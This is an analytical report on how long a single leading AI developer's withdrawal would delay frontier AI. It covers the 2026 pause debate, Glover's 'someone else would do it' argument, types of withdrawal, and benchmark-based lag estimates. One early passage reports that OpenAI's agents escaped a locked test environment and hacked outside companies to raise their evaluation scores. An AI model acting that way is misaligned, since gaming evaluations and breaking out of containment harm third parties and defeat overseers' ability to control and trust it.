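# Estimating how much one leading developer's withdrawal would delay frontier AI

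## The claim that another developer would simply take over

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models come from three companies: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). All three are leading developers, meaning that each one's best model is at, or within a few months of, the frontier, which is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, whether or not it has released the model. If one of them withdrew, meaning that it stopped advancing the frontier, the other two would continue, as would the companies behind them. Another developer would probably build what the first company would have built next, but would do so later. That extra time is the delay, and much of the argument over whether a worried company should stop by itself is about whether the delay would be long enough to be worthwhile.

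This became a practical question in 2026. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, attributed the change to the companies' own disclosures. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4 the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies then signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development.

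By October, the companies' warnings had grown into suggestions that the industry coordinate to slow down, as the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). The petition's signatories granted that no single company could ease off under "intense competitive pressure". These calls for a joint slowdown left open what a company that believes its own warnings should do while no agreement exists.

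### What a developer would be stopping

A developer makes a model in two main stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. In post-training, the developer turns this predictor into a usable assistant or agent by training it further on examples of good answers, human ratings, and tasks such as programming where software can check the result. Both stages use compute, which is processing capacity measured in chips and hours. Developers also need compute for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models for customers.

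Capabilities research aims to make models more able, for example by finding better training methods. Alignment research aims to make models pursue what people want them to pursue. The line between the two can blur, but a company can stop one and continue the other, and it can stop training without shutting down its products. In Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause explains that training of new models would slow, while inference could go on as before. Anthropic chose a mild form of partial stop in November, when it decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller research.

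Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and trail the three leaders by some months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so an American company's withdrawal cannot delay capabilities that the best one already has.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case against stopping alone runs as follows.

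1. If one leading developer stops, another will reach the same capability.
2. It will do so soon after the first would have.
3. So short a gap buys no safety.
4. Therefore a developer that stops alone achieves nothing.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argued that precautions require money and time, so only a company with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up, and everybody would take more risk. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the critic Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), attributed similar reasoning to company leaders, who he said believe that they cannot stop the AI race but can race more safely than their competitors.

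The first two premises are predictions about how developers behave and how fast they catch up. The following sections test both and estimate the size of the gap that the third premise relies on. Whether a gap of that size would improve safety depends on what people would do with the time. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that delay is the only effect of a withdrawal. If stopping also influenced rivals, governments or public opinion, the company's decision would still matter even if all four steps looked sound.

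### Glover's weapons scientist

The argument is much older than modern AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover analyzed it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but truthfully adds that somebody else will do the work if they refuse. Glover pointed out that a hired killer or an overseer at a gas chamber could offer the same excuse, since there is always another applicant. Most people would not take the excuse seriously in those cases, yet anyone who judges acts by their consequences has trouble saying what is wrong with it.

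Part of Glover's answer concerns acts that make only a tiny difference. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have some moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm comes in degrees, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it rather than none, which he called the principle of divisibility. The principle does not apply to cases with a sharp cut-off, such as an election, where an extra vote for a candidate who would have won anyway does not change the result.

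A withdrawal that delays some capability by only three weeks still has an effect, though a small one. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on the paper, explains a related mistake that Glover called a size illusion, in which people move from "my gift will not end the famine" to "my gift will make no difference to anyone". In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace suspected a similar habit among people worried about AI, that of thinking "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time", though Grace allowed that this diagnosis might be unfair. There is still a reasonable defence of the third premise, because if the precaution that matters takes a year to build, an extra three weeks may leave everyone just as exposed. Anyone who holds the third premise is in effect betting that the delay would be too short to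 help in this way.

When an act seems to make no difference, Glover advised looking at its side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do useful research instead, which the other applicants might not have looked for. A refusal on principle may also shift colleagues' opinions, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without seeming hypocritical. Some side effects reinforce themselves. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it drops and even fewer buy it. Glover called such processes spirals and thought that people tend to underrate them. He accepted that side effects are not always decisive. By this reckoning, an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job in sight might do best to accept. The same would not hold for someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell, and a leading AI developer's position is much closer to Russell's than to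 the obscure scientist's.

Glover was less sympathetic to refusing whatever the result. He discussed a line from Solzhenitsyn, roughly that the lie may come into the world but not through me, and objected that other people are likely to suffer so that the refuser can stay blameless. His argument therefore doesn't support a company that wants to stop merely to avoid blame. But it gives any company that continues a reason to check whether its replacement is as certain, and the side effects as slight, as they must be for "another developer would take over" to excuse it.

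Glover's weapons scientist is a poor model for an AI company in one respect. If the scientist refuses the job, the next applicant takes it, and the number of people working on the weapon stays the same. A developer that withdraws leaves no such vacancy, because its rivals were already at work. The total effort shrinks unless its researchers, chips and customers move to those rivals. Glover could stipulate that a replacement was waiting, but anyone who makes the same claim about AI has to support it with evidence.

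### The exchange over "Against SURA"

Alexander restarted the dispute in October 2026 with an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. It applies to companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that aligning AI is a grave and unsolved problem. Under SURA, these companies must stop, the employees must quit, and the countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not they expect the race to go on without them.

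Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he worries about Plan C, his name for what remains if Plan A fails. Under Plan C, the careful companies race now to widen their lead over the careless ones. When AI is close to becoming superhuman and truly dangerous, they pause among themselves, put everything into making one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. A careful company that stops today gives up the lead it would have needed for that later pause. Alexander had made a similar argument years before. According to Grace's 2022 essay, an earlier post of his argued that slowing down would mostly hold back the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless ones would get there first.

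This differs from the plain replacement argument, in which stopping achieves nothing. Alexander argues that stopping does harm, because a worse company takes over. He still needs the first two premises, but he can hardly accept the third as it stands, because Plan C depends on a fairly short gap greatly improving safety, provided that the right company is ahead.

The fullest reply on the practical side came from Geoffrey Irving, a former safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who was also chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) complained that Alexander had attacked the crudest form of the idea. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped capabilities research, meaning all its frontier training runs and perhaps its small capability experiments too. The company decides which of its own teams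 and projects this covers, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It moves people to alignment and product work rather than simply firing them. If other companies don't join the pause, it resumes training.

A conditional pause of this sort limits the company's loss. If nobody follows, the company has lost the time it spent paused but kept all or most of its staff, revenue and competitive position. Any gain would come from rivals' responses, which the replacement argument treats as fixed. Glover would have recognised this as a spiral, though he would also have warned that nobody can say in advance where one starts.

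Irving also denied that companies would find it easier to promise "we will stop if the others do". Such a promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which he thinks companies tend not to do. This objection is reasonable, but it also applies to his own proposal, because the pausing company must at some point decide that its rivals have not followed. In an interview with Tom Reed, Irving guessed that agreement among fewer than ten people could produce a slowdown, and said that the companies' heads wanted to hear only about steps that were not unilateral.

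Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, conceded more to Alexander. He agreed that a global pause will probably not happen and that many of the good outcomes run through Plan C, and he called this Alexander's strongest point. He disagreed about the effect of one more company or employee stopping. He thought Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee carried out SURA in full, but he found it unclear whether a single company's withdrawal or a single resignation would help or hurt, and he expected reasonable versions to help even Plan C. His summary of the beliefs that could justify SURA includes the claim that racing burns valuable time. This amounts to a claim about delay, because if a leader's work brings dangerous systems closer for everybody, stopping that work gives some of the time back.

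In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C itself. He argued that, despite its careful tone, it amounts to the openly nationalist case for racing, which holds that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should get there first. Any company can believe it is the good guys. Buterin's test is whether the world would be better if everyone acted the same way, which he credits to Alexander's earlier writing, and he thinks Plan C fails it.

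Glover had found this "what if everyone did it?" test inadequate. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he held that a fair description of an act has to include what other people will do, and that the test then tends to give the same answer as asking about one's own act alone. If the description leaves out what others will do, a state in a nuclear stand-off may conclude that it should disarm, and be destroyed as a result.

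Alexander's answer to Buterin, which Ben Pace quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), uses the same example. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the careful companies, but he rejects pressing the better side to surrender once bargaining has failed. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace replies with cases in which the better side's project is itself lethal. In one, firing more than a hundred warheads would kill all the world's crops, so a country that stockpiles them to get ahead of an aggressor threatens everyone too.

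Neither set of analogies accounts well for time. A country that surrenders loses the war, whereas a developer that withdraws changes both who arrives first and when, and the change in timing could matter a lot or very little. Timing also matters for Plan C. A company a year ahead of its rivals would have a year to spend on safety at the end, but its withdrawal today might also delay the frontier by roughly a year. A company three weeks ahead could stop without slowing AI much, but would have only three weeks to spend on safety. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. Alexander's side can answer that a month with a nearly superhuman system is worth far more than a month now, which may well be right. But it is hard to maintain both that the next developer is too close behind for stopping to matter and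 that the leader will have plenty of time for safety.

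## Kinds of withdrawal and ways to measure a delay

A developer can withdraw by pausing on Irving's terms, in which case it still employs its researchers and uses its chips, or by closing, in which case its competitors can hire the researchers and rent the chips. Any estimate of delay therefore depends on what the developer stops doing and on what happens to its staff, its chips and the models it has already released.

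### Five kinds of withdrawal

| Withdrawal | Staff | Chips | Released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing one training run | Stay, though some may change projects | Run experiments, serve customers or finish other models until the run starts | Stay on sale |
| Halting frontier training but not research | Keep looking for better methods | Run small experiments and serve customers | Stay on sale |
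| Halting all capabilities research | Move to alignment or product work, or leave | Serve customers and run safety experiments | Stay on sale and gradually fall behind |
| Shutting down | Look for other jobs | Go to other users | Go off sale, except for copies of open-weight models |
| Being bought | Work for the buyer, or leave | Go to the buyer | Stay on sale if the buyer wishes |

A recent example of a postponed run is Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company's current models stayed available. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning (post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) to alignment and related projects. The decision therefore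 combined a postponement with a partial cut in capabilities research. The length of the delay is not fixed, since the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

A company could halt only frontier training or all capabilities research. The two look much alike from outside, because in both cases the company stops producing stronger models. But if only frontier training stops, researchers can still use small experiments to find methods that make the eventual training run cheaper or better, and rivals may learn of some of them. Irving would accept either version, and wants the company to adjust its definition of a pause over time to fit what other companies and countries do.

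A sale is the hardest of the five to classify. If the buyer is another leading developer that merges the two research programmes, there is one fewer independent effort, but its staff and machines still contribute to frontier research. If the buyer lets the company carry on as before, the sale is not a withdrawal. A buyer that wanted only the products might end the research, which would resemble the third row of the table.

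All five start from the world as it is now. What would have happened if the company had never existed is a separate question, though people easily confuse the two. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes its founding idea as making AI less dangerous than it would have been without the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also acknowledges that being in the lead gives a company more influence over how others behave but accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

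Even if he is right about the record, we can't infer from it what a withdrawal in 2026 would do. Judging the past requires guessing where the company's founders would otherwise have worked and which of its methods others would have found without it. A withdrawal now would not undo any of that history. A company may have sped up AI a great deal over the years and still cause little delay by leaving, because its rivals have already learned what they could from it. Conversely, a company that contributed little for years could cause a large delay if it has recently become the one that others follow.

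### Delay as the difference between two dates

Delay is the difference between two arrival dates for the same capability:

delay = (first arrival at any developer, given the withdrawal) − (first arrival at any developer, without it)

Arrival means that a developer has the capability, even if only inside the company. At most one of the two arrival dates (with the withdrawal and without it) will ever be on record. The other must come from a model or someone's judgement, so people often use the lag instead, which is the time by which a follower trails the leader. The lag can be observed, but it can overstate or understate the delay. A follower three months behind might take less than three extra months if it hires the leader's former staff, and more if it had been relying on the leader's ideas.

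A slip in one company's schedule is also different from a delay to the frontier. Suppose that the leader would reach some capability on 1 June and its closest rival on 22 June. If the leader postpones its work by six weeks, to 13 July, the rival gets there first and the frontier is delayed by three weeks, assuming that the rival's date does not move. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness makes six weeks a sacrifice for Anthropic, but it also limits how much a postponement by Anthropic alone can hold back the frontier.

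Measuring a delay requires estimating the date without the withdrawal as carefully as the date with it. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time and compute on post-training them anyway. If so, the announced pause would be a gap in the company's normal cycle, and the true delay would be shorter than six weeks, perhaps zero. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. Neither had evidence about Anthropic's original schedule, which an outsider would need to work out the length of the delay.

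### Which capability

The same withdrawal can delay one capability by weeks and another by days. Anthropic's next model will start pretraining at least six weeks late, so it will probably arrive late by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The calculation assumes that Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks.

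A restriction that applies repeatedly delays distant capabilities more than near ones. Amodei proposed a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it to help develop the next, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that keeping this wait in place while AI takes over AI research would delay an AI that fully automates that research by a median of about two weeks, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. For superintelligence, which is further off still, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that the 14-day wait would cause a delay of 37 days.

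A company keeps developing stronger models during a waiting period, unlike in a withdrawal, but waiting periods still show how delays can add up. Each new model has to wait before it can help build its successor. The total delay stays fairly small because researchers meanwhile use the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly weaker. These estimates agree, but that is only weak evidence for their exact size, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model.

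A withdrawal would not delay some capabilities at all. Suppose one requires a new kind of chip, from a factory that will open in three years whatever the AI companies do. A leader's withdrawal might set research back by two months this year, but if the researchers would otherwise have spent those months waiting for the factory, the capability would arrive on the same day. A claim that a withdrawal "would delay AI by two months" therefore can't be checked unless it specifies what would be delayed.

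### One-time shifts and slower progress

In a one-time shift, the frontier is delayed by a fixed amount and then advances at its old speed, so every later capability arrives late by the same amount. If the withdrawal lowers the speed of progress, the delay keeps growing. For example, if progress runs at 90 percent of its former rate, a capability that was a year away takes 1/0.9 years, or about 1.11, a delay of roughly six weeks. One that was three years away arrives four months late. In general, if progress slows by a fraction *s*, a capability that was *t* years away is delayed by *t* × *s*/(1 − *s*) years.

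At the end of the first year, this slowdown would have delayed the frontier by the same six weeks as a one-time shift, and the two delays would differ only later. A postponed training run is likely to produce something close to a shift. A permanent end to one company's research could lower the rate of progress, because its contributions would be missing every year. If rivals expand enough to restore the old speed, the delay stops growing and the slowdown becomes a shift.

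Calendar time is also an uneven measure when progress is speeding up. According to ABC News, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If the same were true of the whole field, a six-week delay now would hold back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year ago, though it would still give regulators and safety researchers only six weeks.

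### Catching up after a pause

A delay can also shrink after the pause ends. People who worry about this point to an overhang, a situation in which developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, describes two simple models of what happens when a leading company pauses bigger training runs and then resumes them.

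In one model, underlying progress continues during the pause, and the company quickly catches up to it afterwards. The pause delays little beyond what would have arrived while it lasted. In the other model, the company resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a pause of length *t* permanently sets its capabilities back by *t*. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

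How quickly a company can catch up after a pause depends largely on how far compute can substitute for experience. One of the post's test questions is how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, a model would have been if somebody had done an equally large training run in 2018. If it would have been only a little weaker, chips were the main constraint and a company that returns with more of them can catch up quickly, but if it would have been far weaker, the methods found in between mattered a lot. The post leans towards the view that a company would not catch up fully, partly because developers learn by doing: a very large run goes better for a company that did one a tenth of the size a year before. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment, talented staff and better research tools, which feed further progress, and a pause interrupts this cycle too.

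These arguments concern a policy that limits everyone's training, and they apply less well to one company stopping alone. Its rivals keep earning money, building tools and publishing some of what they find, so the curve still rises in its absence. The returning company can learn from their work and buy better chips than it had before, but its income and recruitment may have suffered. It could well regain its old level faster than a whole industry would after a joint pause, but the frontier would have advanced in the meantime.

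The two models also imply different outcomes for the leader's position. If the company resumes at its old rate, it loses its lead, as Alexander fears. If it returns to the underlying curve, it regains most of its lead, but the lasting delay is small. A critic can object either that a pause wastes the lead or that later catch-up will erase the delay. To make both objections at full strength against the same pause, the critic would need to explain why rivals would catch up but the company wouldn't.

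How much the company can catch up depends partly on whether its researchers keep working during the pause. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposed making companies wait before using new models internally but letting them continue training during the wait, partly because delaying training creates an "algorithmic overhang", in which better methods accumulate and the next run benefits from all of them at once. AI Impacts doubts that a company barred from larger runs would find such methods any faster than usual, and notes that some of them only work, or only become the best choice, at larger scale. Even at the usual speed, though, a company that halted training but continued research would return with months of unused improvements that it would lack if it had halted research too.

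Partial catch-up can shorten the time between the first alarming systems and the dangerous ones, which a single delay figure does not show. A commenter on the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* pointed out that progress may drift back towards its earlier trend after a temporary slowdown, so that powerful AI arrives later but the final stretch before it is shorter. Suppose a pause delays the first clearly alarming systems by six months and truly dangerous ones by four. People then have two months less between the warning and the danger. Such a pause could do more harm than good, since safety researchers can learn more from systems close to the dangerous ones. A one-time shift leaves this interval unchanged, and a lasting slowdown lengthens it.

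### Awkward cases

If a leading developer ends its capabilities research but keeps selling its best model, nobody loses access to anything, so the delay applies only to capabilities beyond that model. Rivals can still study the model and train on its outputs, which should make the delay shorter than after a shutdown. But the company still uses its chips to serve customers and keeps many of its staff, leaving fewer of both for rivals, which should make the delay longer. Which effect is larger is an empirical question. A company that keeps training new models but doesn't sell them hasn't withdrawn in the sense used here, because the frontier includes unreleased models. As AI Impacts observes, such a company can still learn how to build stronger ones.

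The delay also depends on when the leader stops. Stopping one month before a breakthrough might delay it by a year if no other developer was close, or by a few weeks if the idea was already circulating. Outsiders rarely know that a breakthrough is a month away, so a fair estimate made in advance has to average over the times when the company might stop. If the company instead shuts down a month after the breakthrough and deletes the unreleased model, the delay is zero under a strict reading of the definition, because a developer did once reach the capability. For a shutdown, it makes more sense to count only developers that are still operating.

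A company could also stop without telling anyone. Rivals would then keep spending as if it were still competing, until they noticed that its releases had stopped. A public stop might lead some of them to slow down, as Irving hopes, or to speed up and take its customers. It is therefore useful to estimate the delay first with rivals' plans held fixed, and then to add their reactions separately. Those reactions depend on whether anyone believes the announcement. Another comment under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argued that one company's halt is not credible without assurances and probably does little about the wider race. If rivals agree, a public stop may affect them no more than a silent one.

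Finally, the company that withdraws may be in second place. If the leader would have reached a capability on 1 June regardless, the withdrawal of a rival due to reach it on 22 June causes no delay. In practice, nobody knows the dates that precisely. If the second-placed company had a 40 percent chance of reaching the capability first, its withdrawal would cause some delay on average, and more if the leader had been borrowing its ideas or racing to stay ahead of it.

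Its exit could also change how much time the leader has to spare. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander imagines one careful company with a six-month lead, or two careful companies with a joint lead of two months. If the second-placed company is careless, its withdrawal can lengthen a careful leader's lead without delaying the frontier. If the company that withdraws is one of the careful pair, the other still has the two-month lead, but perhaps with fewer safety researchers to use it.

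## How far behind the leader the next developers are

Published estimates of the lag for 2026 range from a few weeks to about a year, partly because they compare different developers and use different methods.

### Three ways to measure a lag

The crudest method is to compare release dates, which is informative only when the models are about equally capable. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, four days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Kimi K2.6 was clearly the weaker model, so the four-day gap understates how far behind Moonshot was.

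The second method is to pick a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and measure how long after the leader the follower reached the same score. The estimated lag depends heavily on the benchmark chosen. In April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. It scored 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 91 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months older (CAISI 2026). On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. DeepSeek therefore looks about two months behind on GPQA Diamond but much further behind on PortBench.

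The third method is a composite index, which combines many benchmarks. CAISI uses item response theory, a technique for rating exam candidates and exam questions together. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

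The research group Epoch AI publishes a similar index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, which is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, released on August 7, 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on November 18, 2025). The frontier passed Kimi K2.6's level between those two releases, so the model's lag was between 5.0 and 8.4 months. If the frontier rose at a constant rate between them, it reached 151.6 around September 24, which makes the lag 6.8 months.

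A gap in points can also be converted directly into months. On its release day, Kimi K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model then on sale. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of 5.3 months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the lag grew to 6.6 months.

These answers are all less exact than they look. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and its upper end is above GPT-5.5's score. Much of the error is probably common to all the models, since their intervals are skewed in the same direction, so it affects comparisons between them less. Even so, differences of a point or less mean very little.

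All of these calculations measure a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. Estimating the effect of a withdrawal requires the forward-looking gap, but that gap has to be forecast, so nearly every published lag is backward-looking.

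### The American leaders

If one leading developer withdraws, the most important lag is that of the next company, which for now is American. The table lists each model that set a new public record on Epoch AI's index from August 2025 to April 2026, and when another company first matched its score. The scores come from Epoch AI, except Claude Fable 5's score of 160, which comes from scaling01.

| Record-setting model | Released | First match by another company | Released | Days between |
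|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Aug 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Nov 18, 2025 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Nov 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Dec 11, 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | Dec 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Feb 5, 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | Feb 5, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Feb 19, 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Feb 19, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Mar 5, 2026 | 14 |
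| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | Mar 5, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Jun 9, 2026 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Apr 23, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Jun 9, 2026 | 47 |

The median gap is 47 days and the longest is a little over three months. Small differences in score can change these figures a lot. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored a tenth of a point below GPT-5. If that counts as a match, Anthropic trailed GPT-5 by 3.6 months. Otherwise it trailed by six months, until Opus 4.6 came out.

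The shortest gaps are too short for a rival to have built its model in response to the leader's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that instantly understood a rival's new model would need to launch a new training run, which might take three months. GPT-5.4 Pro appeared 14 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so OpenAI must already have been well into developing it, and would presumably have released it at about the same time if Google had stopped in February. This supports the second premise of the replacement argument, that another developer would get there soon, at least for models that rivals have already started.

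Another widely watched ranking, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has been even more changeable. The index combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that Fable 5 entered the index in June at 64.9 points, about five ahead of GPT-5.5. Later in the summer, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* put Fable 5 at 60, one point behind Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5's score probably fell because the index changed on June 16 to give more weight to agents' work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as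 well as in the models.

Google's position changed the most. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that the company's best public model ranked tenth, below a new one from Meta, and that industry insiders were asking whether Google could still catch up. Google had not yet released its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was due in June. Eight weeks later, on October 28, its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, although only selected users could try it. By November 18 Google had a slightly stronger model, Gemini 4 Neon, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

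Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart fits this record, though it may slightly overstate the gaps. CA23's guess that Anthropic will end up less than a month ahead is also well within the range. But a single figure for the leader's lead doesn't show how often the leader changes. A company may be 50 days ahead in spring and 50 days behind by autumn, so the delay from its withdrawal would depend heavily on when it withdrew.

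### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Open-weight and Chinese models, two groups that overlap heavily, are further behind the leader. Their lag matters mainly if several American companies stop together.

For open-weight models, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, find an average lag of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found the previous October. They also find an average gap of eight index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests a longer lag. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain eight points. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the lag in months, unlike the gap in points, depends on which older model counts as matched, as with Opus 4.5. Four months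 may therefore be too low.

The UK AI Security Institute measured the same gap for hacking skills and found that recent open models perform like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks than on narrow tasks.

Estimates of China's lag vary more:

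- Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.
- CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in its May report.
- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that Chinese model, released in June, to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, which is a lag of six months. In cyber tasks it resembled Opus 4.6, which was four months old.
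- For Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, scaling01 estimated 4.4 to 5.3 months using Epoch AI's index and only 1.2 to 1.6 months using Artificial Analysis's.

Kimi K3 caused the most excitement. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one popular test of web design and coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted its release with American officials' and executives' earlier belief that China was six to twelve months behind. A week later the British and American institutes published a joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running any code the model chose on the target, which the strongest American models achieved in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a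 company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which is harder to use than a length of time. Near the top of a test with a maximum score, a gain of 3 percent can take many months. On an index like Epoch AI's, where the zero point is arbitrary, a percentage difference is meaningless. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 9 percent in May and 3 percent after a DeepSeek release in September. China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months. His estimate is much shorter than CAISI's figures,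 and the article doesn't give the measurements behind it.

Amodei gives a longer range in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, where he writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in the answer, since a longer lead makes a slowdown look easier to justify, but most people who publish such figures have some interest in them. CAISI, for example, belongs to one of the two competing governments. But it chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private, which is more than the developers did. On present evidence, five to eight months seems the best estimate of China's overall lag for the middle of 2026.

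### Whether lags have shrunk

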